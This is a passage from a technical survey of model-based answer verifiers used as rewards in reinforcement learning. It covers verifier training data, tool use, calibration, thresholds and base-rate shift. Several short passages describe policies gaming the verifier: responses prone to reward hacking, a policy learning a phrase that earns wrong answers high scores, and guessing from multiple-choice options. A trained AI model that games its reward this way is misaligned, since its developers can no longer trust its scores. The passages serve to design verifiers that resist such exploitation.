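A verifier's size matters more for mathematics than for overall accuracy. Chen and colleagues trained verifiers with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and on the unfamiliar datasets the smallest was 95.5% accurate and the largest 96.6%. Those datasets include sentiment labels and multiple-choice questions, which all the models judged well. On the 1,948 mathematics answers, F1 was 80.0% for the smallest and 90.1% for the largest. These F1 scores and the published accuracies imply that the largest accepted 391 correct answers and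 the smallest only 314, so the smallest rejected at least about a fifth of the correct answers. A 14-billion-parameter version did as well as the largest.

During training, the next update has to wait for the verifier's verdicts. Du and colleagues score 1,024 responses in each step. At the output lengths in the table, Qwen3-235B would write 1.9 million tokens per step to verify them, and CoSineVerifier would write about 98,000. If the policy's responses average 16,000 tokens, the policy writes about 16 million tokens per step, so a small verifier's output adds little. Reading whole responses would add more computation, because the verifier would have to process all 16 million. A hybrid reduces both the reading and the writing by sending the model only the answers that the rules reject.

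### When the verifier should run code

Feng and colleagues illustrate the need for calculation with a physics problem in which the verifier must compare

$$\frac{97}{21\sqrt2-3}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{7\sqrt2+1}{3}$$

The two are equal if the products of each numerator with the other denominator are equal. The first product is 97 × 3 = 291. The second is

$$(21\sqrt2-3)(7\sqrt2+1)=294+21\sqrt2-21\sqrt2-3=291$$

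Both expressions are therefore the same number, about 3.633, although the two strings have little in common apart from √2. A verifier that outputs only a verdict has to recognize the equality without writing any steps. One that reasons in text has to multiply correctly, and an error in any term would change the verdict. A verifier with a Python interpreter can evaluate both expressions in one line of code.

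A rule-based checker with a computer algebra system can also do this if it can parse both answers. In a hybrid, running code is therefore most useful when the model has to interpret the answer first. For example, a policy might leave the gravitational acceleration as *g* where the reference has a number, or state a speed in words with an unusual unit. The model can turn such an answer into an expression and leave the arithmetic to the code interpreter. Feng and colleagues also gave their verifier a unit-conversion tool.

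A code-based check still needs a rule for which differences are acceptable. The fraction 109/30, about 3.6333, differs from the correct value by less than 0.005%. One of Xin's checkers used a tolerance of one part in 10,000, which would accept this fraction, although it is wrong if the question asks for an exact value. For exact answers, the verifier should simplify the difference symbolically or calculate it to many digits. For formulas, it can substitute several random values for the variables, since two different formulas may agree at a single point.

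The verifier's program often contains text that the policy wrote, so it has to run in an isolated environment with a time limit. As with rule-based checkers, the developer should track crashes separately from rejections.

### Collecting answers and labels

Each training example for a verifier consists of a question, a reference answer, a model's answer and a label. The models' answers should come from many models because the policy's style will change during training. Chen and colleagues collected 191,600 responses from 19 models on 24 datasets. They varied the prompts by including or omitting worked examples, a request to reason and a required answer format. Liu and colleagues used 53 models, and Feng and colleagues used 14. The training set should also contain rollouts from the project's own policy, including later checkpoints of any earlier run.

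A dataset is less varied when many of its answers are to the same few problems. In xVerify's training set, 2,958 of the 15,838 mathematics examples come from AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, two competitions with 70 problems in total by the paper's count. In the set of unfamiliar datasets, all 1,948 mathematics answers come from one benchmark with 283 problems. Because errors cluster by problem, the scores on that set are less precise than they would be if every answer were to a different problem.

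Labelling tens of thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so developers often ask several models to label them and keep the answers on which the models agree. This can remove the hard examples, which the verifier most needs for training. Suppose three models each label 10,000 answers, and each is correct on 99.5% of the 9,000 easy answers and 70% of the 1,000 hard ones. If their errors are independent, all three agree on 98.5% of the easy answers but only 37% of the hard ones.

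| | Easy answers | Hard answers | Hard share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| All three judges agree | 8,866 | 370 | 4% |
| Judges disagree | 134 | 630 | 82% |

Filtering for agreement discards 630 of the 1,000 hard answers, and 27 of the 370 that remain are still mislabeled because all three judges are wrong. That number would be higher with related judges, which tend to make the same mistakes.

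The CompassVerifier pipeline partly has this problem. Liu and colleagues built the basic training set from the 54,420 answers on which DeepSeek-V3 gave the same verdict under several prompts, and put most of the valuable disputed answers in the test set. The verifier was therefore trained on cases of medium difficulty and tested on the hardest ones. Agreement between prompts is also weak evidence that a label is right, since one model can make the same mistake under every prompt.

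Feng and colleagues took the opposite approach. They had three models judge each of 1.14 million answers three times, and kept only the roughly 63,000 answers on which the nine verdicts were not unanimous. They used majority votes by o3 to label those with more than three dissenting verdicts. This filter selects answers that are hard to judge, but it also discards every answer on which all nine verdicts were wrong. These losses are likely to be systematic, since two of the judges were Qwen3 models and the third was CompassVerifier-32B, which Liu and colleagues built on Qwen2.5.

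Selecting for disagreement also changed the mix of subjects. The judges disagreed on only 3% of the mathematics answers but on 61% of those from KORBench, a set of puzzles with invented rules. The general mathematics and science sources together supplied 64% of the candidates but 46% of the selected answers. A developer building a physics verifier should set quotas for each type of answer before filtering.

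Comparing rules with one strong judge is cheaper than collecting nine verdicts. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* reports that human annotators sided with o3 in 94% of the 168 disagreements between Math-Verify and o3 that form Principia VerifyBench. A developer who used o3 alone to label such disagreements would get about 6% of them wrong. That may be tolerable in training data, but people should label any disagreements that go into the test set.

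### Near misses, rewrites and invalid responses

Real wrong answers are often far from the reference, so a verifier can learn to reject them without learning where the boundary between correct and incorrect lies. Hard negatives are wrong answers that closely resemble correct ones. One VerifierBench item asks for a list of words in alphabetical order, and the response's only mistake is putting "octennial" before "ocean". In physics, useful hard negatives include a missing factor of two, a reversed sign, the wrong unit prefix and an interval with the wrong endpoint.

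Training on equivalent rewrites of answers teaches the verifier to accept unfamiliar forms. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o write three to five versions of each reference answer, turning 2700 into 2.7 × 10³ or "two thousand seven hundred". They also rewrote the final answers in model responses. A rewritten wrong answer is still wrong, so the training data includes unusual notation labeled both correct and incorrect. If only correct answers appeared in unusual forms, the verifier could learn to accept anything that looked elaborate.

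A model that rewrites answers in equivalent forms sometimes changes the value by mistake, and the verifier then learns from the wrong label to accept an error. Liu and colleagues checked their rewrites with a computer algebra system, and experts reviewed some of them. Pairing each checked rewrite with a slightly wrong answer in the same notation would prevent the verifier from using an answer's form to predict whether it is correct.

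Training data should also include responses that end abruptly, repeat themselves or refuse to answer. CompassVerifier has a third verdict, invalid, for these cases. Liu and colleagues argue that such responses need separate treatment because they are particularly prone to reward hacking. General models handled them poorly and were especially bad at detecting repetition and truncation.

The invalid label also covers defective questions and incomplete references, which training should handle differently from truncated rollouts. A truncated rollout should receive a reward of 0, as it did in the runs by Du and colleagues, so that the policy learns to finish. If the question or reference is defective, the developer should remove the problem, because a reward of 0 would penalize responses at random. Separate labels for bad responses and bad problems would let the training code distinguish these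 cases.

Developers sometimes add examples that an early version of the verifier gets wrong to its training data. Feng and colleagues had o3 write difficult cases, kept those that their verifier failed, and used them as templates for the next round. After four rounds they had 9,456 examples. The method finds weaknesses efficiently, but it also raises the share of wrong labels. If o3 mislabels 2% of the cases and the verifier independently misjudges 10%, the two disagree on 11.6% of cases, and in about 16% of those disagreements the verifier is right and the label is wrong. People should check a sample of the selected failures before training on them.

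### xVerify, general-verifier and CompassVerifier

The table compares three published verifiers. The entries for CoSineVerifier describe the version that uses tools.

| | xVerify | CompassVerifier | CoSineVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 14 models from five families, 0.5B to 32B | Qwen2.5, 3B to 32B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 |
| Output | Correct or incorrect | Correct, incorrect or invalid | Brief reasoning, optional tool call, verdict |
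| Training examples | 43,204 | 96,832 | 29,339, then 9,456 |
| Main source of labels | GPT-4o and people | DeepSeek-V3 | Three models and o3 |
| Training method | Fine-tuning of added weights | Fine-tuning of all weights | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning |

For xVerify, Chen and colleagues labelled every response twice with GPT-4o, using a different prompt each time. People then checked everything in the test sets, but only the disagreements and the harder mathematics problems in the training set. The team trained with QLoRA, which keeps a compressed copy of the base model fixed and adjusts a small number of added weights. This takes little enough compute that they could compare 14 base models. On their own mathematics test, the 7-billion-parameter version was 96.4% accurate, compared with 95.8% for GPT-4o and 86.7% for Math-Verify.

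xVerify did much worse on complicated formulas. On the formula answers in VerifierBench, the 8-billion-parameter version had an F1 of only 24.8%. The published scores of all the models imply that it accepted no more than about a fifth of the correct formulas. VerifierBench consists of disputed cases, so recall on ordinary formulas would be higher. Even so, a policy that often writes unusual but correct expressions would lose much of its reward. This fits the strictness that xVerify showed on mathematics in the VerifyBench results of Li and colleagues, discussed earlier.

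General-verifier comes from the General-Reasoner project by Ma and colleagues (2025), which replaced rules with a small generative verifier so that the policy could train on questions from many subjects. Liu and colleagues place it among the projects that distil verification, in which a small model learns from a large model's judgments. With 1.5 billion parameters, it is the smallest of the well-known verifiers that write out their reasoning. Its main weakness is instability. Its false-positive rate ranged from about 1% to 42% across the evaluations described earlier, which used different prompts and answers. A developer who uses it should therefore keep its original prompt.

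Liu and colleagues designed CompassVerifier to judge the formulas and multi-part answers that earlier verifiers judged badly. They added two kinds of synthetic data to the basic training set. The first has 18,118 examples with rewritten formulas from 14 scientific and engineering fields. For the second, experts examined about 5,000 answers and recorded why verifiers misjudged them. The researchers grouped these reasons into patterns, turned the patterns into 34 templates and generated 24,294 examples. They also varied the prompts and cut out parts of long responses so that the verifier would not depend on one format.

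They measured the effect of each addition on the 7-billion-parameter version:

| Training data | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic set and neither addition | 84.0% | 79.8% |
| With rewritten formulas | 86.7% | 82.8% |
| With examples from error patterns | 86.4% | 82.0% |
| With both | 87.5% | 83.4% |

Each addition helped, and together they raised accuracy by 3.5 points, less than the sum of their separate gains. The improvement may be smaller on other data. The test set came from a pool of about 5,000 human-labelled answers, apparently the same pool the experts drew the error patterns from. No test item appears in the training data, but the synthetic examples may target the kinds of mistake in the test.

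Formulas remained the hardest answer type for CompassVerifier. The 7-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 61.2% on them, compared with 96.6% on multiple-choice questions. The 32-billion-parameter version reached 71.4% on formulas. It also improved on sequences, and its F1 on multi-part answers was 89.2%, up from 75.0%.

### Training CoSineVerifier to use tools

Feng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone did not teach a 4-billion-parameter model to verify with tools, as the model made faulty calls and got stuck repeating them. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned it on 29,339 examples in which a model had called a tool and reached the right verdict. They removed the hidden reasoning from these examples and dropped responses of more than 200 tokens, which explains why the finished verifier writes so little. They also excluded the tools' output from the training loss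 so that the model would learn to write the calls rather than imitate the results.

After this stage, verdicts that involved a tool were right only 77% of the time. Sixty steps of reinforcement learning raised this to 90%. The reward for the verifier, which is separate from the reward that it later gives a policy, depends on both the verdict and the use of a tool:

| | Tool used | No tool used |
|---|---|---|
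| Right verdict | 1.5 | 1 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 | −0.5 |

Let *p*ₜ be the chance of a right verdict with a tool and *p*ₙ the chance without one. The expected rewards are 1.5*p*ₜ and 1.5*p*ₙ − 0.5, so using a tool pays whenever

$$p_t > p_n - \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The reward therefore favours a tool call even if the call lowers accuracy by up to 33 percentage points. It also favours running Python to compare two identical option letters. The bonus may be useful early in training, when the model is still learning to use tools, but a developer could reduce it later or give it only for answers that need calculation.

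The finished verifier was more accurate than o3 on both test sets in the earlier table and used less than half as many tokens. A 4-billion-parameter version without tools, which outputs only a verdict, scored 85.4% and 85.9%, so the version with tools was ahead by 6.5 and 3.8 points. This gap can't be attributed entirely to running code, because the two versions started from different Qwen3 models and were trained differently. Feng and colleagues describe ablations that remove a training stage or the extra data, but none that compare the same training with and without an interpreter.

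Their error analysis is also weaker evidence for tools than it appears. They report that inaccurate calculation accounts for 25% of verification failures, the largest share. But they define this category as cases in which "the final numerical value is mathematically incorrect", and the other categories include truncated and incomplete answers. These descriptions fit faults in the answers being judged, so the 25% figure doesn't show that a verifier miscalculated in a quarter of its mistakes.

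None of these projects chose its verifier by false-positive rate at high recall, which matters most on hard problems. Feng and colleagues report only accuracy for CoSineVerifier.

### Which verifier trains the better policy

Better verdicts are useful only if they lead to a better policy. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and changed only the verifier. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers over 32 attempts per problem.

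| Verifier during training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 34.1 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Math-Verify | 63.1 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| Tencent's 7B verifier | 80.5 | 17.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.2 | 19.8 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.6 | 19.6 | 15.4 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 82.2 | 21.2 | 17.3 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 83.3 | 21.2 | 17.2 |

Replacing rules with any of the models more than doubled the AIME 2025 score. The choice among the models mattered much less, and the larger CompassVerifier did no better on AIME than the smaller one, despite its higher accuracy on VerifierBench. A general model with a suitable prompt came within two points of the best result on AIME 2024. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so gaps of a point or two are weak evidence of which verifier is better.

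The training data help explain the large gap between rules and models. Liu and colleagues removed every problem with an integer answer, which rules check most reliably. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, rules did better than a model judge, but that judge apparently did not see the reference answer. The two experiments suggest that a model-based verifier helps when it has a reference answer and the answers are hard for rules to check.

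Feng and colleagues also compared verifiers in training, using a stronger policy and 42,000 competition problems. They report that CoSineVerifier improved scores by 1.7 to 6.6 points on AIME 2024 and 1.8 to 6.0 on AIME 2025, and that Math-Verify was among the weaker alternatives. The policy and verifier both started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. A verifier does not need to be larger than the policy, because comparing an answer with a reference is easier than finding the answer.

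*Reasoning over mathematical objects* tested the same idea on data that rule-based verifiers handle badly. Its training set, the Principia Collection, has 248,000 synthetic problems in mathematics and physics, and every answer is an equation, inequality, interval, set, matrix or piecewise function. To choose the training verifier, the researchers compared Math-Verify with 13 model-based verifiers on Principia VerifyBench. They picked OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with 95.24% of the human labels, and used o3 to score the finished policies.

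Four policies trained on this collection gained between 7 and 18 points on a benchmark of similar problems and 7.5 to 17.5 points on AIME 2024, whose answers are plain integers. The AIME gain matters because GPT-OSS-120B and o3 come from the same developer and may accept the same wrong expressions, which is much less likely when the answers are integers. The AIME gain also suggests that Du and colleagues lost useful training problems when they deleted those with matrix answers to protect their verifier.

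The choice of verifier mattered most on the data that were hardest to verify. In the ablation, the best policy came from combining GPT-OSS-120B with training data that excluded multiple-choice questions. Those questions are a problem even with a good verifier, because a policy can guess the right option or work backwards from the choices. When the researchers removed the options from one set of questions, Qwen3-235B's score fell from 69% to 56%. Du and colleagues avoided this problem by rewriting multiple-choice questions to require short answers.

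These results weaken the case for training a dedicated verifier when a strong general model is affordable. Two projects from 2026 used no dedicated verifier for their main training data. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* used GPT-OSS-120B, and P1-VL used rules. UloRL trained a dedicated verifier but does not report its size or error rates, or test how much it contributed to the policy's improvement. The remaining reasons to train one are speed, cost and the need to enforce a specification that general models don't follow reliably.

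### A starting design for physics

For a physics project like P1, a sensible first version would be a hybrid of rules and a model that checks each part of an answer separately. In the bubble problem described earlier, the rules would compare the speed and the time each with its own reference. If they rejected only the time, the model would receive the question, the policy's time, the reference time and the permitted range. The model would then not have to judge several results at once, which verifiers do less well, and a correct speed couldn't make a wrong time look more plausible.

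The training examples should come mainly from answers that the rules reject, because those are the answers the model will judge. Two unrelated models can label them, and people can settle the disagreements and check some of the agreements. The developer can then add equivalent rewrites and near misses to cover rare units and types of expression. The data should be split by problem, so that no problem appears in both the training and test sets, and each set should include some of the hardest human-labelled cases.

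The developer can start by prompting a general model with the specification, then train a small model on the same data and compare the two models' errors by answer type. If running code reduces errors only for numerical expressions, the system can send those to a version of the verifier with a code interpreter and use direct verdicts for the rest.

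## Calibrating the verdict and choosing a threshold

Many model-based verifiers can output both a verdict and a probability that the answer is correct. A developer can use this probability to make the verifier stricter without retraining it, or to send doubtful answers to a stronger judge. Both uses require calibrated probabilities. For example, about 80% of the answers given a probability of 0.8 should be correct.

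Papers on verifiers often use "calibrated" more loosely. *PRECISE* (2026), which uses language models to judge search results, calls a judge ideally calibrated when it scores relevant results near 1 and irrelevant ones near 0. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls scores better calibrated when they separate correct from incorrect solutions more reliably. Feng and colleagues list accuracy, calibration and speed as requirements for a verifier in reinforcement learning, but do not measure calibration.

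A verifier can be well calibrated without separating correct answers from wrong ones, and it can separate them without being well calibrated. If half the answers are correct, a verifier that gives every answer a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but does not separate them at all. A verifier that gives every correct answer 0.6 and every wrong one 0.4 separates them perfectly but is badly calibrated, because those probabilities should be 1 and 0.

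### Getting a probability from a verifier

When a verifier outputs its verdict directly, it computes a probability for every possible next token. If "yes" has a probability of 0.72 and "no" has 0.08, the developer divides 0.72 by their total, 0.80, to get a score of 0.9 for "yes". *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the verdict token's probability as a reward. This requires no extra computation, but the most likely alternatives to that token may not be verdicts. In one test in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of language-model judges, the most likely alternatives to the chosen verdict letter were punctuation and fragments of text. The other verdict letters each had a probability below one in 20 billion, which reflects the output format more than certainty about the answer.

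The verdict token's probability is even less informative when the verifier writes out its reasoning first. Once a generative verifier has written that two expressions are equal, it will almost certainly output "yes", even if its reasoning could easily have reached the opposite conclusion. *Cherry-pick Override* concludes that token probabilities cannot reveal uncertainty in a judge that reasons before its verdict.

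Repeated sampling avoids this problem. The developer runs the verifier several times and uses the share of runs that accept the answer. With eight runs, however, the estimate of a true acceptance rate of 0.8 has a standard error of 0.14, and verification takes eight times as much compute. The share also measures only how consistent the verifier is. A verifier that always misses a dropped minus sign will accept the same wrong answer all eight times. When Su and colleagues took majority votes from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the number of votes made little difference to its agreement with GPT-4o, which suggests that the extra runs mostly repeated the first verdict.

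A developer can also train an output layer, or head, to produce the probability. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026) does this with a 210-million-parameter model that reads the question, reference and answer together. For judges that write out their reasoning, *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trains linear probes, simple classifiers on the model's internal activations. A trained head learns to predict the labels in its training data, including their mistakes. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, those labels came from another language model that agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time, so an output of 0.99 estimates the probability that this other model would label the answer correct.

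Finally, the developer can ask the verifier to state its confidence as a number. This works even when a provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, but *Calibrating LLM Judges* cites several studies in which stated confidence was too high. Stated confidence may still be better calibrated than token probabilities. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared the two methods on 490 pairs of responses, with the judge predicting which response in each pair was better. Averaged over bins, stated probabilities were off by 0.12 and token probabilities by 0.27. Even so, when the judge stated a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 that the first response would win, that response won only 46% of the time.

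Letting the verifier reason for longer may not improve its calibration. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash's overconfidence on climate statements grew from 6 to 21.3 percentage points as its reasoning budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that, on questions models got wrong at every reasoning depth, calibration error rose by 7 points for o3-mini but only 2 for Claude between the lowest and highest depths. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), however, longer reasoning went with lower stated confidence, and calibration worsened modestly in small models beyond 10,000 tokens. These experiments measured models' confidence in their own answers, so a developer should measure calibration with the verifier's actual prompt and reasoning length.

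Some rewards between 0 and 1 are not probabilities of correctness. P1's reward of 2/3 means two of three parts were right. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) similarly gives partial credit to responses that meet some of an instruction's requirements. *RLPR* (2025) uses no verifier and rewards the policy according to the probability the policy assigns to the reference answer. The methods below apply only to a verifier's probability that an answer is correct.

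### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, a developer groups labelled answers into bins by the verifier's predicted probability that they are correct, then compares each bin's average probability with the share of its answers that are correct. The table shows this comparison for 1,000 invented verdicts, half of them on correct answers.

| Probability | Answers | Average probability | Correct answers | Share correct |
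|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 400 | 0.04 | 36 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 60 | 0.30 | 24 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 40 | 0.50 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 100 | 0.70 | 60 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 400 | 0.96 | 360 | 0.90 |

A reliability diagram plots the last column against the average probability. For a calibrated verifier, the points lie on the diagonal. This verifier's points lie above the diagonal at low probabilities and below it at high probabilities, so it is overconfident in both its rejections and its acceptances.

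The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert a_k - c_k\rvert$$

where bin *k* has *n*ₖ of the *N* answers, an average probability of *c*ₖ and a share *a*ₖ correct. In the example, the five bins contribute 0.020, 0.006, 0, 0.010 and 0.024, for an ECE of 0.060.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also reports a version that counts only the bins where the probability is too high. Its value for the example is 0.034. This version is useful for a verifier because an inflated probability can get a wrong answer rewarded. Either measure is unreliable when bins are small. With 20 answers in a bin and a true rate of 0.7, the observed share has a standard error of 0.10, so a perfectly calibrated verifier could look as bad as the one in the example.

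The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability *p*ᵢ and the outcome *y*ᵢ, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

If every answer has its bin's average probability, the Brier score in the example is 0.121. Only 0.004 of this comes from miscalibration. The other 0.117 arises because correct and wrong answers share bins, and adjusting the probabilities cannot remove it. The Brier score therefore measures a problem that ECE does not. Always answering 0.5 would give an ECE of 0 but a Brier score of 0.25.

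### Recalibrating the probabilities

Temperature scaling corrects probabilities that are too extreme. It converts each probability to log-odds, divides by a constant *T* and converts back:

$$p' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The developer chooses the *T* that makes the labels most probable. For the table this is about 1.43, which moves 0.96 to 0.90 and 0.70 to 0.64 and reduces the ECE from 0.060 to 0.011. Because there is only one number to fit, a few hundred labels may be enough. But temperature scaling leaves 0.5 unchanged, so it can't correct a verifier whose probabilities are all too high. Adding a constant to the log-odds can correct that error.

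Isotonic regression can fit a correction of any shape, as long as a higher original probability never gets a lower corrected one. In the table, the share of correct answers already rises from bin to bin, so the method would replace each probability with its bin's share. If only 45 of the 100 answers in the fourth bin were correct, that bin's share would fall below the third bin's 0.50, and the method would merge the two bins and give both 65/140, or about 0.46. This flexibility requires more labels, particularly near the probability at which the verifier starts to accept answers.

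If the verifier ranks a wrong answer above a correct one, neither method can reverse the order. The developer should fit the correction on one set of problems and test it on another. The data can come from an audit that labels a larger share of some strata than of others, but the developer must then weight the labels to restore the original proportions, because calibration depends on the base rate of correct answers.

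A single correction may not suit all types of answer. If answers given a probability of 0.9 are correct 97% of the time for integers but only 70% for formulas, the average can look fine while the verifier accepts far too many wrong formulas. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) studies judges that compare two responses. It refits the scale for each judge and dataset, and finds approximate calibration for most combinations. However, in 11.6% of the comparisons where the judge chose a winner, it had given that winner the lower score. Developers who take the verdict and the probability from different parts of the output should check for the same contradiction.

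A generative verifier could also learn to state calibrated probabilities. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes RLCR, which rewards a policy for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of its stated confidence. If the true chance of being correct is *p*, the expected penalty is smallest when the model states *p*. But Ma and colleagues found that RLCR made policies less accurate than ordinary training did, and they avoided this loss by rewarding the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. Both papers study a policy's confidence in its own answers, so the method still needs testing on verifiers.

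### What researchers have measured

The most relevant measurement comes from Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, whose verifier compares answers with references. Its raw probabilities were reasonably calibrated, and a temperature of 1.75 brought the calibration curve close to the diagonal. However, a language model produced most of the labels, and the curve seems to combine tasks with very different base rates of correct answers. BLEURT, an older text-similarity metric in the same comparison, scored 85% on AIME 2025 and 18% on a set of simple word problems. A method that rejects every answer would get these scores if about 15% of the AIME answers and 82% of the word-problem answers were correct. The verifier may therefore be well calibrated across all the tasks combined but poorly calibrated on competition mathematics.

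They also found that accuracy barely changed over a wide range of thresholds. This is convenient for scoring models, but it means few answers have intermediate probabilities. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would remove few false positives, because most wrong answers the verifier accepts have probabilities near 1.

Other measurements come from different tasks. *When Slower Isn't Truer* (2025) reports an ECE of 0.11 for a judge trained to assess the truthfulness of answers from models that also process images. The studies of paired responses measure how well a judge predicts preferences, not whether it recognises equivalent answers.

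None of these studies measured a verifier's calibration on a policy's rollouts while the policy was training on the verifier's verdicts. Su and colleagues trained policies on verdict probabilities but did not measure whether those probabilities were calibrated. Gupta and Joshi's recommended reporting list includes error rates at the start and end of training, but not calibration. Developers therefore have no published evidence of how quickly a reference-based verifier loses calibration during reinforcement learning.

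### Choosing the threshold from costs

Let *c*_FP be the cost of accepting a wrong answer and *c*_FN the cost of rejecting a correct one. If an answer has a probability *p* of being correct, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*_FP and rejecting it has an expected cost of *p c*_FN. Accepting is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

If a false positive counts four times as much as a false negative, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. In the example, the verifier would accept the 400 answers in the top bin, of which 40 are wrong, and reject 140 correct ones. The total weighted error is 4 × 40 + 140 = 300. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would accept 60 more correct answers but also 40 more wrong ones, which raises the weighted error to 400.

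The rule needs calibrated probabilities near the threshold. If answers scored 0.85 are correct only 70% of the time, accepting one has an expected loss of 0.30 × 4 = 1.2, compared with 0.7 for rejecting it. The rule also assumes a fixed loss for each error. In training, that loss depends on the base rate and on whether the policy can learn to repeat the error, so the ratio of 4 is a judgement, and the developer should vary it to see how much the threshold changes.

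Gupta and Joshi point out that some researchers advise developers to prioritise precision, while others recommend maximising Youden's *J*, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. These goals can lead to very different thresholds. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct and the base rate of correct answers is *b*, accepting it raises recall in proportion to *p*/*b* and the false-positive rate in proportion to (1 − *p*)/(1 − *b*). *J* therefore increases whenever *p* is greater than *b*. On problems that the policy solves 10% of the time, a verifier that maximised *J* would accept an answer with an 85% chance of being wrong.

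### When the base rate changes

Suppose a developer calibrates a verifier on problems that the policy gets right half the time, then uses it on problems that the policy gets right a tenth of the time. An answer that the verifier scores at 0.9 now has only a 0.5 probability of being correct. On the original problems, correct answers were nine times as likely as wrong ones to receive that score. On the new problems, wrong answers are nine times as common as correct ones, so the two factors cancel.

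Bayes' rule gives the general correction. If *b* is the base rate in the calibration data and *b*′ is the new one, then

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

The table applies the correction to a verifier calibrated at a base rate of 50%. The last column gives the uncorrected probability that corresponds to a true probability of 0.8.

| New base rate | What 0.9 means | Uncorrected probability equivalent to 0.8 |
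|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.973 |
| 2% | 0.16 | 0.995 |

The last row is hard to use. A developer would need to find no errors in about 600 labelled answers to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 0.5%, and most calibration sets have too few answers with such extreme probabilities.

If the policy improves on a fixed set of problems, the base rate rises, and an unchanged threshold becomes stricter than necessary. Replacing solved problems with harder ones is more dangerous because it lowers the base rate and makes the threshold too lenient. Hybrid verifiers have a similar problem from the start, since the model judges answers that the rules have rejected, and few of these are correct. Huang and colleagues found a base rate of 17% among such answers. At that rate, a probability of 0.9 from a verifier calibrated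 on balanced data corresponds to an actual probability of about 0.65.

The correction assumes that only the base rate has changed, and that the distribution of scores within correct answers and within wrong answers has stayed the same. Harder problems can violate this assumption if their correct answers take unfamiliar forms. Exploitation violates it because the policy learns to produce wrong answers that get high scores. Suppose 45% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones originally scored about 0.9. If the policy learns a phrase that raises the share of wrong answers with that score to 15%, then at a base rate of 10%, an answer that scores 0.9 has a 0.25 probability of being correct, but the correction still gives 0.5.

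Estimating the new base rate from the verifier's own acceptances makes this worse. With 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, a verifier accepts 14% of answers when 10% are correct. If exploitation raises the false-positive rate to 25%, it accepts 32%. A developer who still assumes the old error rates would infer that 30% of answers are correct and adjust a score of 0.9 to 0.79, so the exploit would make the verifier more lenient. People or an independent judge should estimate the base rate instead.

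### Leaving some answers undecided

A verifier can abstain when its probability is neither high nor low. Researchers call this selective prediction, and they use "coverage" for the share of cases that a system decides. P1 and other verifier papers instead use "coverage" to mean recall. A verifier that decides every answer has full coverage in the selective-prediction sense, even if it rejects half of the correct answers.

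The usual way to choose how much to decide is to plot the error rate among the decided answers against the share decided. The example gives three points on this curve, with probabilities above 0.5 counting as acceptances:

| Decided when the probability is | Share decided | Error rate among decided answers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 or above 0.8 | 80% | 9.5% |
| Below 0.4 or above 0.6 | 96% | 14.6% |
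| Any value | 100% | 16.0% |

Luo and colleagues note that only the order of the scores determines this curve, so a badly calibrated system can still have an excellent curve. The curve also combines both kinds of error, so a developer who worries mainly about rewarding wrong answers should plot a second curve for accepted answers alone.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses a held-out set with human labels to set the uncertainty threshold above which the model abstains. The threshold is chosen to keep the error rate among decided cases below a given level, with a given degree of confidence. This guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the labelled ones. The resemblance gradually fades during reinforcement learning, so the developer would have to label new rollouts and recompute the threshold.

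The training algorithm still needs a rule for undecided rollouts. Suppose a verifier accepts three of eight rollouts, rejects three and leaves two undecided. The table shows the advantages under three ways of handling the undecided rollouts.

| Treatment of undecided responses | Accepted | Rejected | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Drop from the group | +1 | −1 | 0 |
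| Escalate, and one proves correct | +1 | −1 | +1 or −1 |

Giving an abstention a reward of 0 treats it the same as a rejection. Su and colleagues do this in their prompt, which tells the verifier to reject anything unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. This rule encourages the policy to write clearly, but it also penalises correct answers in unusual forms.

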